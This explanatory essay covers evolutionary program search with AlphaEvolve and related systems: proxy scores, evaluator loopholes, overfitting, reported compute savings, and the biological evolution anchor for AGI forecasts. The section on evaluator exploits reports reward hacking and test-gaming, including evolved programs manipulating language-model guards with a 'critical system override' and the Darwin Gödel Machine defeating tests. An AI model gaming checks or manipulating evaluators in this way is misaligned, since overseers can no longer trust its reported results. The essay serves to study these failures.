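Most of the problems Cheng and colleagues chose were fast and cheap to search. Their searches ran for 70 to 400 iterations, took between 40 minutes and 12 hours, and cost at most $20 each. These times exclude preparing the prompts and evaluators, which typically took the researchers a few hours to a few days. The searches were fast partly because they mostly used simulators instead of real systems. A simulator can be orders of magnitude faster, and its code is short enough to fit in a prompt.

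### Proxies

A simulator is a proxy, a fast measurement used in place of a slow one. The database simulator in *Barbarians at the Gate*, for instance, models every operation as taking the same amount of time. A schedule that exploits this simplification could perform better in the simulator than on a real database.

For training recipes, the usual proxies are small models and short runs, and both can rank recipes in the wrong order. Suppose that after D billion tokens, a model's error is 2.0 + 2/√D with recipe A and 1.8 + 2.6/√D with recipe B. After 4 billion tokens, A has the lower error, 3.0 to B's 3.1. The two are equal at 9 billion, and by 100 billion B's error is 2.06 and A's is 2.20. A search that stopped every test at 4 billion tokens would discard B and build on A.

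Selection makes this worse, because a search that scores short runs favours recipes that learn quickly at first. Population-based training has this bias when it copies networks that lowered their learning rate too early. Results from small models can mislead in the same way. For example, the advantage of new optimisers over AdamW shrank as models grew.

A proxy is more useful the more closely it tracks the real measurement. Suppose both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.5. The best of 1,000 candidates by proxy will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but will average only 1.6 on the real measurement, which is about as good as the best of 12 candidates tested in full. Such a proxy is worth using only if it takes less than about an eightieth as much compute as the full test.

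Developers can reduce the risk by testing the most promising recipes at several sizes and extrapolating the trend. This catches many false leads, but testing at each extra size uses money that could have paid for more candidates.

### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

Even a fast and precise evaluator may reward something other than what its designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers, chosen from 90 submissions. Many involve a badly chosen fitness function or a bug that the search exploited.

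Peter Krčah, for example, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the body part that started nearest the ground. This time the search produced tall, thin creatures that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluator gave every program full marks. Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake landing aircraft gently, and some candidates applied a force too large for the computer to store. The simulator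 recorded that force as zero, which earned a perfect score.

AlphaEvolve found loopholes of the same kind. *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) describes one in a problem about convex polygons. The aim was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally distant from four others. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. Georgiev and colleagues then divided each polygon's error by the square of its shortest side, which removed the benefit of bunching corners together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner is equally distant from three others, but none that worked for four.

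The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the shape only at certain moments might miss it cutting through a wall in between. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time, which made the results easier to trust. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02% of the known optimum. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

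When an evaluator uses language models, evolved programs can also raise their scores by manipulating those models. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that found a $110 prize by questioning guards, some of whom might lie. Small language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but the program earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the guards, and the winning one earned the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" that required them to tell the truth.

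In a related game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by asking a small language model about it. They came to phrase their questions in ways that sometimes got the model to reveal the function. The researchers then allowed only yes-or-no answers, which prevented this, but the model often got those answers wrong.

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't test everything the user asked for. In a tiling problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the user asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size. The evaluator tested only grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 9, 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

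AlphaEvolve still matched the best known result on 36 of the 67 problems and improved on 23, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but people had to notice and close each loophole. Agents that rewrite themselves carry the same risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes raised its score by defeating a test instead of solving the problem behind it.

More search makes such failures more likely. Suppose one program in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A run that tests 100 programs has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a run that tests a million will almost certainly find one. Once that program has the top score, selection copies it. An evaluator that has worked well in small runs may therefore fail in a large one.

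### Overfitting to a small test

Even a sound evaluator can give misleading scores if it uses too few problems. Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidates on 100 problems, and each candidate has a 50% chance of solving each one. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the top-scoring candidate will appear to solve about 66% of problems. With 2,500 problems, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and the top score to about 53%. But each evaluation then takes 25 times as much compute, so the search can test far fewer candidates with the same total compute.

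A search can also adapt its programs to the particular problems in the test. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examined this using programming contests that have a public score, which guides the search, and a private score, which decides the final ranking. It rescored the best programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of run and problem. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The percentages are rough because there were only seven or eight cases per system on average, but the public score is clearly not a reliable guide to the private one.

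The standard remedy is a held-out test. In the spot-instance search, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of their recorded workloads to guide the search, then reported results on the full set. This is weaker than a held-out test because the final score includes the workloads that guided the search. If the new policy's advantage were 14% on those and only 4% on the rest, the average would still be 7%. Reporting results on the other 70% separately would show whether the gain carries over to workloads the search hadn't used.

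A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers compare ten finished programs on it and publish the best score, they are selecting for luck again and need a third set of problems for an unbiased estimate. A held-out test cannot catch a flaw that it shares with the original test. For example, an evaluator that accepts an empty list as sorted will accept it on new problems too.

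### Where cheap and trustworthy scores exist

Mathematical constructions come closest to the ideal, because a computer can often check them quickly and exact arithmetic removes the loopholes that rounding creates. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which covers AlphaEvolve's use in theoretical computer science, says that results in such fields must be either checked by a computer or certified by an expert. Some hardware design also comes close. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's proposal to remove unnecessary bits from a chip's arithmetic circuit had to pass robust verification.

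Kernels are nearly as suitable, because timing one takes seconds and the evaluator can compare its output with that of a trusted version. A kernel that passes this test can still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Cheng and colleagues make a similar case for performance problems in computer systems, where it is usually easy to check that a load balancer has assigned every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. They found that algorithms for such problems are the main contribution of more than a third of the papers at leading conferences in the field. But they acknowledge that simulators that are accurate and take little compute are hard to build for complex systems such as operating systems and databases.

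Prompts and agent scaffolds are harder, because each test runs a language model on many problems and small benchmarks are easy to overfit. For training recipes, the finished model's error on new text is a fairly trustworthy score, but measuring it thousands of times takes too much compute. Short training runs take little enough compute to repeat that often, but their scores are less reliable.

Other parts of research have no good automatic score, such as choosing a worthwhile question, deciding whether an explanation is correct, and judging how a model will behave in situations that no test covers. Expert judgement is slow, and if a language model replaces the expert, the search can learn to exploit the model's errors. Forecasts of rapid progress therefore depend partly on how much of AI research is easy to check.

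Even in computer systems research, less than half of the work is easy to check. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, 31 PhD students estimated that designing algorithms and evaluating them took about 42% of their research time. If evolutionary search made both instantaneous, a project would finish at most 1.7 times as fast, because the students would still have to formulate the problem, build the evaluator and write the paper.

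## What evolved code has saved in training AI

Google reports savings from evolved kernels, job schedulers and chip circuits, all of which can be scored quickly and fairly reliably. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues announced four such improvements and gave figures for the overall effect of two.

### Google's savings in 2025

One improvement was to Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still idle, and Borg then can't use those processors. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

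−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalise imbalance. A machine on which the job would take 40% of both scores −2.8, while one on which it would take 20% of the processing capacity and 60% of the memory scores about −4.1.

The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This saving continues but does not grow by another 0.7% each year. Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and measurements after deployment confirmed the result.

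AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size. Google used half of the matrix shapes it had collected to guide the search and held out the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

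These two figures give a rough estimate of the kernel's share of the training time. At 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7% less time. If that saves 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 0.01/0.187, or 5%, of the total. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%.

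When a kernel takes up nearly all of an operation's running time, speeding up the kernel speeds up the whole operation almost as much. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to computation on encrypted data, using Google's AI chips (TPUs). One operation took 10 milliseconds, of which a single kernel took 9.4. Within 24 hours on 100 chips, AlphaEvolve cut the kernel to 3.5 milliseconds and the whole operation to 4, making the operation 2.5 times as fast. Two other operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

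The other two improvements from 2025 are harder to convert into savings. AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel about 32% faster, but the kernel was for running a trained model on GPUs, not for training one, and Google did not report the kernel's share of the running cost. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Google's chip-design software independently made the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) nevertheless wrote in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve had sped up the design of the next TPUs by finding more efficient circuits.

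All of these figures come from Google. The held-out tests and the measurements after deployment make the 0.7% and 23% figures more credible, but outsiders can't check them without access to Google's data centres and training code. The encryption results are easier to check because the search started from published libraries. In one account of the kernel work, Google says the engineering time fell from several months to days, but in another it says from weeks to days.

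### The reports of 2026

A year after the announcement, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing its next TPUs. They quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying a circuit design was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the chip. They didn't report how much faster or cheaper this made the chip, and they gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

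Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its general infrastructure. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to delete from fast memory when it fills up, while earlier work on such policies had taken months. It also reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%. New compiler strategies that drew on its results cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. These savings may help AI development indirectly, but the report contains no estimate of how much.

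Customers reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and said the model's quality also improved. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the search tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. That is an average of one every five minutes, so the tests must have been short or run in parallel. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, reported that models of the forces between atoms trained and ran about four times as fast.

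These are the customers' own claims, published by the company that sells AlphaEvolve, which probably left out customers who gained little. The doubling at Klarna and the 1% gain at Google could both be accurate, because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient, while a company that trains fewer models probably has more room for improvement.

### The systems-research study

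The October 2025 Berkeley-led study of computer systems that produced the spot-instance policy also included five problems in running AI models. Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve and compared the results with the best existing solutions.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Balancing the load between GPUs | Same balance, rebalancing 5 times as fast |
| Deciding which GPUs should run which models | 18.5% cheaper |
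| Reordering a table so a language model can reuse earlier work | Similar reuse, reordering 3 times as fast |
| Skipping parts of the attention computation | 7% better on average |
| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, 14.2% worse at predicting text |

The load-balancing problem comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. If one GPU holds several popular experts, the other GPUs have to wait for it. DeepSeek's open-source balancer, which assigns experts one at a time to the least busy GPU, took 540 milliseconds. An unnamed AI company's private version took 19.6 milliseconds.

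The evolved program sorts the experts by load and assigns them to GPUs in a zigzag. With loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four GPUs, it assigns the first four experts from left to right and the rest from right to left, so every GPU has a load of 9. It calculates all the positions at once, and it ran in 3.7 milliseconds. The company's version already used a zigzag, but its code was not public, so the language models had probably not seen it in training.

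Making the balancer five times faster speeds up the model by much less than that. If a system rebalanced once a minute and had to stop each time, saving 16 milliseconds would make it 0.03% faster. A faster balancer could also run more often and respond sooner when the load changes, but the study doesn't measure that benefit.

The reported speed-up also varies. A summary table in the October paper gives 2 times instead of 5, and a December follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives 13. The follow-up tested three search systems on ten problems, nine of them from the earlier study. It gave each run 100 iterations and repeated it three times with each of two language models.

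The repeated runs make the spot-instance result look less reliable. OpenEvolve had found the original policy in a single run of 400 iterations. Across the repeated runs, its average cost was 107.4 with one language model and 112.7 with the other, compared with 101.7 for the published policy. GEPA did better, averaging 95.7 and 99.1. On a problem about moving data between clouds, the search had matched the published cost in October, but the December paper reports no improvement. On most of the other problems, at least one search system beat the human solution on average. The researchers measured most of these gains in simulators, so the savings on real systems may be smaller.

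### A 1% saving in days of progress

Algorithms improve even without evolutionary search, so one way to judge a saving is to ask how long ordinary progress takes to produce the same gain. A 1% cut in training time lets a developer do 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as much training in the same time. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the equivalent number of days is

365 · ln(1.0101) / ln(g).

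Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60.

| Improvement per year | Days of progress equal to a 1% saving | 1% savings needed to match a year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 | 109 |
| 6 times | 2.0 | 178 |
| 16 times | 1.3 | 276 |
| 60 times | 0.9 | 407 |

The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different measures. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of how well language models predict text, in which Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. Epoch AI's later estimate of about six times a year is based on benchmark scores. That rate should be higher, because reinforcement learning and other training after the text-prediction stage can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting text.

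The estimate of 16 to 60 times comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He looked at how little computation newer models need to match the scores of earlier models. Matching a score can be much easier than reaching it first, partly because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP learns from one trained with 10²⁵, the estimate counts only the smaller model's 10²³ FLOP.

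The lower rates seem more appropriate for a saving in the training of a leading model, so the 1% is worth two or three days. The 0.7% from Borg is worth about 2.3 days at the threefold rate, but it applies to all of Google's computing, much of which is unrelated to AI. Klarna's doubling is worth 230 days, but only for its own pipeline.

The conversion only compares value, because the published rates count the FLOP needed to reach a result. A faster kernel performs the same FLOP in less time, so it doesn't contribute to those rates. It has the same effect as buying slightly more hardware.

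Three days of progress can still be worth a lot of money. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, far more than the $10 to $20 that a typical search in the Berkeley study cost. (AlphaEvolve's searches probably cost much more, but Google has not published the amount.)

### Whether the savings add up

To speed up progress by a tenth, from a factor of 3 a year to about 3.35, a developer would need to find 11 savings of 1% every year. That seems possible for a company with many kernels to improve and a search that takes days instead of months. Doubling the pace would take 109 such savings a year, or about two a week.

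Savings in different parts of a training run add up. If two kernels each take 5% of the time and both become 23% faster, the run takes about 2% less time. Repeated improvements to the same kernel each save less than the one before. The first 23% speed-up saves about 1% of the original run and the second about 0.8%. The total can never exceed the kernel's 5% share.

If every part of the training run became 23% faster, the gain would equal about 69 days of progress at the rate of threefold a year. If a run already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, better kernels can make it at most 2.5 times as fast, which equals ten months of progress. Further gains would have to come from new hardware or from algorithms that need fewer operations.

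Savings can also overlap, as with the TPU circuit, where another tool removed the same unnecessary bits. Others last only until a developer moves to a new chip or changes the shapes of its matrices, because a rule tuned for the old ones may no longer be the best. Some of each year's searches then only restore an earlier saving. Engineers would also have found some of the improvements themselves, and in those cases the search only produced the saving sooner.

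The engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%. If improving a kernel takes days instead of months, engineers can improve more of them or work on something else. How much that speeds up research depends on what they do with the time, which Google has not reported.

### General coding models on a training task

General coding agents can now do similar work without an evolutionary algorithm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a task that the company gives to every model it releases. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs and times it, and repeats. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours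 to reach 4 times.

The comparison between models is informative because the starting code and the checks were the same. But Anthropic points out that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold figure doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times as fast. Code that spends most of its time waiting for data, for example, can become many times faster after a simple fix. Engineers have already removed most of this kind of waste from production training systems.

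*AVO* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a general coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, as the mutation operator in an evolutionary search for attention kernels. The comparison is more demanding because experts had already optimised both baselines, Nvidia's own kernel and FlashAttention-4, for the same generation of chips. Even a gain of a few per cent over them would be a real improvement.

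Faster training code also speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up training. Suppose a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for small training runs. If the runs become 3 times as fast, the project finishes 1.07 times as fast. If they become 52 times as fast, it finishes 1.11 times as fast, and no further improvement in the training code could raise that to 1.12. The model's result on the task improved 17-fold in a year, but that improvement would make the project less than 4% faster.

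This calculation may understate the benefit, because researchers could respond by running more experiments. But Anthropic says that people remain much better than its models at choosing goals, and that human code review became a bottleneck as its models wrote more code.

Results on small problems may not hold at full scale either. In another experiment at the company, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

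## Biological evolution as an estimate of the computing that general intelligence needs

Natural selection is an evolutionary search too, and it produced human intelligence without a designer. Some forecasters have therefore used it to estimate how much computing general AI might need. An early version of the argument came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI with flight in 1976: birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The version that puts a number on the computing runs as follows:

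1. Blind evolution produced human intelligence.
2. We can estimate how much computation that took.
3. Anyone with that much computing could repeat the search and get a similar result.
4. General AI therefore needs at most that amount.

### The 2020 estimate

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020. Her report forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to make several guesses, which she called anchors, at how much computing such software would need, and worked out when developers could afford each amount. The largest is the evolution anchor, an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have ever performed.

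Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first is the time since animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. The other two cover only nematodes, tiny worms of which 10²⁰ to 10²² are alive at any time. Leaving out larger animals makes little difference. Even today's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would add only 7 × 10²⁴ to the nematodes' 10²⁵, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none.

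Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate from insects. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, depending on the detail. They concluded that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer with a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. Over the whole year, that comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. (The low end looks like a slip, since their inputs give a speed of 10³⁴ and a total of 3 × 10⁴¹, close to Cotra's figure.)

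The evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP both in the passage that Sempere quotes from Cotra's report and in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of the criticisms. A later commentary, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives it as 10⁴⁵. The higher figure matches a separate estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil, which may explain the confusion.

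Cotra's other anchors are much lower.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Computation of one human brain over a lifetime | 10²⁷ |
| Training a network as powerful as the brain (three versions) | 10³² to 10³⁷ |
| The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and used it as a cautious upper estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her combined forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Under the evolution anchor alone, the chance would have reached 50% in about 2090.

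### Observer selection

Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but this may be weak evidence that it would do so again. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligent life appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Anyone who wondered about the odds would still live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded there. We would see the same success however rare it was, so a repeat of the search might fail nearly every time.

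How serious this is depends on what you should conclude from the fact that you exist, which philosophers haven't settled. Suppose a billion planets have life, and intelligence evolves either on one in ten of them, giving 100 million civilisations, or on one in a million, giving 1,000. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours the case with more observers, here by 100,000 to 1, and the worry about rare success mostly disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both cases contain observers, so your existence favours neither. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to the self-indication assumption because it settles the question with almost no evidence.

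If we reject it, we need evidence undistorted by the selection effect. One kind is convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability. Our existence guarantees that our ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't require octopuses to become good at solving problems. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains separately, from a common ancestor with a very simple nervous system, so getting that far probably didn't take extraordinary luck. The argument doesn't cover the further evolution of human-level intelligence, which happened in only one lineage.

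Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evidence still allows intelligence to be exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many specific ways in which that could be true, so evolution should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. Erdil estimated a correction for the remaining doubt, which according to Ahuja and Schmidt raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Such a correction can be read as the number of planets you would expect to simulate before one produced intelligence. The objection itself sets no upper limit on the correction, so the figure is a judgement about how lucky evolution could plausibly have been.

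### The cost of simulating a world

Cotra's calculation counts only nervous systems. Sempere objects that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. A rerun of evolution would therefore have to simulate the animals' surroundings too, just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

How much simulating the environment adds depends on how detailed the simulation is. Sempere estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 500 billion FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP. A weather-forecasting supercomputer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would add less than a hundred-millionth of that total over the same period.

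A single game of Minecraft could not serve as the environment for 10²¹ worms, however. In the evolution anchor, each animal's nervous system takes 10,000 FLOP per second, so an environment that needs more than that per animal would take more computation than the nervous systems. If every worm needed as much as one game, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Cotra had seen part of this problem. According to a comment on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”*, she accepted that such environments would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game.

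*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by meanderingmoose, argues that estimates of evolution's computation should not single out neurons. Counting the brain's computation makes sense when a child learns, because that computation improves the brain. Evolution improves DNA instead, and a neuron's activity matters only if it affects whether the animal survives and reproduces, which is also true of the animal's heart, its gut and the weather. On this view, a rerun of evolution has to simulate everything down to the molecules. The post arrives at 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but its inputs (10⁴⁴ atoms, one operation per atom per second, 10¹⁶ seconds) multiply to 10⁶⁰, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt use.

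Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this kind of objection. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. An engineer could use abstract problems designed to reward reasoning, and could test an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. Evolution was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It selected for immune systems that could keep up with parasites, produced the same lethal mutations repeatedly, and often favoured a faster life cycle over greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no good way to tell which.

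These savings are plausible, but they weaken the original argument, which was appealing because evolution is known to have produced intelligence. Nobody knows whether a different search, using less computing in an artificial world, would also work. Ahuja and Schmidt faced this problem when they tried to estimate the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because the answer would have rested on speculation about what evolution could have done rather than on what it did.

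A different approach starts from energy instead of simulation. Erdil calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could power if each operation used the least energy that physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, and got lower figures than Cotra's. Their estimates depend heavily on how much sunlight they include. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, all the sunlight reaching Earth in a billion years would power more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so Ahuja and Schmidt must have excluded nearly all of it.

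| Published estimate or correction | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra's original | 10⁴¹ |
| One simulated environment added (Sempere) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy, at the physical limit (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Observer selection (Erdil) | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every atom simulated (meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ |

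The estimates span about 20 orders of magnitude, mostly because of the last row. Without it, they differ by a factor of about five million. The table also leaves out how much computing a more efficient search would save, which nobody has managed to estimate.

### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks no correction can make the comparison useful. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) imagines conversations with forecasters, one of whom has added up the operations of every brain before modern humans, got about 10⁴³, and concluded that general AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He expects them to use computation just as differently. In his view, the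 comparison looks reasonable only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into intelligence.

He adds that the amount of computing needed falls as people learn more about building AI, but that nobody can plot either trend. He also points to a failed forecast. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010.

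Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this criticism but still defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by blind trial and error on the hardest tasks, and that Cotra's model leaves out obstacles such as finding the right training data. He used the model to judge which dates would be surprising rather than to name the most likely year. On Cotra's assumptions, developers in 2100 could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and they would have had 80 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arrival at about two in three by 2100, 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

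The energy analogy doesn't refute this version of the argument, because repeating evolution is, at least in principle, a way of building intelligence, while twenty watts is only the power a finished brain uses. If repeating evolution would work with 10⁴¹ FLOP, then the method that needs the least compute needs no more than that, even if it barely resembles evolution. But this limit holds only if the rerun would work, so it is no more certain than the answers to the objections about luck and the environment. Someone would also have to write an evaluator that rewards general intelligence, which would be far harder than writing one for a kernel or a circle packing.

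A limit can also be correct but too high to be useful. It affects forecasts for the next few years only if it makes it more likely that the amount of computing developers will soon reach is enough. Suppose you knew only that the requirement lies somewhere between the largest training runs today, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the limit. If you spread your probability evenly over the powers of ten in between, a limit of 10⁴¹ would give each tenfold increase in computing a 7% chance of being the one that reaches the requirement. A limit of 10⁶⁰ would give each a 3% chance. The limit does make a difference, but Yudkowsky has the better argument on this point, because most of the forecast comes from the decision to spread the probability evenly, and nothing about evolution justifies that.

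### How far away 10⁴¹ FLOP is

The figure for today's largest runs is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers have probably trained larger models since, but they rarely publish how much computation they used. To reach 10⁴¹ FLOP, a training run would have to be 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large as Grok 4's. On GPUs that cost $2 per hour and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, such a run would cost about $10²³, around a billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

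Exponential growth makes the distance look much shorter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computing available for a leading training run has recently grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, by 10.7. The number of years to an amount X is

log(X / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log(growth per year).

| Amount needed (FLOP) | Years with more computing only | Years with better algorithms too |
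|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ | 26 | 14 |
| 10⁴⁵ | 33 | 18 |
| 10⁴⁷ | 36 | 20 |
| 10⁶⁰ | 60 | 32 |

Counting from mid-2025, developers would reach Cotra's figure in about 2051 with more computing alone, or in about 2039 if algorithms also improved. Multiplying the requirement by 10,000 would delay the first date by only seven years and the second by only four. If these growth rates lasted, the dispute over the environment would hardly matter unless the simulation had to include every atom.

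The recent growth in computing is unlikely to last that long, because much of it comes from companies spending more each year, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for decades. If spending stayed at today's level and the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP without better algorithms would take about 119 years.

In Cotra's model, computing could become at most a million times cheaper, and spending on one project was capped at 1% of US GDP. In 2020 the largest projects cost about $1 million and used about 10²³ FLOP. With those limits and 3% economic growth, a developer in 2090 could afford roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor's requirement by a factor of up to 100,000, which would make 10³⁵ FLOP equivalent to about 10⁴⁰. That is slightly short of the anchor's original requirement, which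 helps explain why the probability on this anchor levels off at around 50% near the end of the century.

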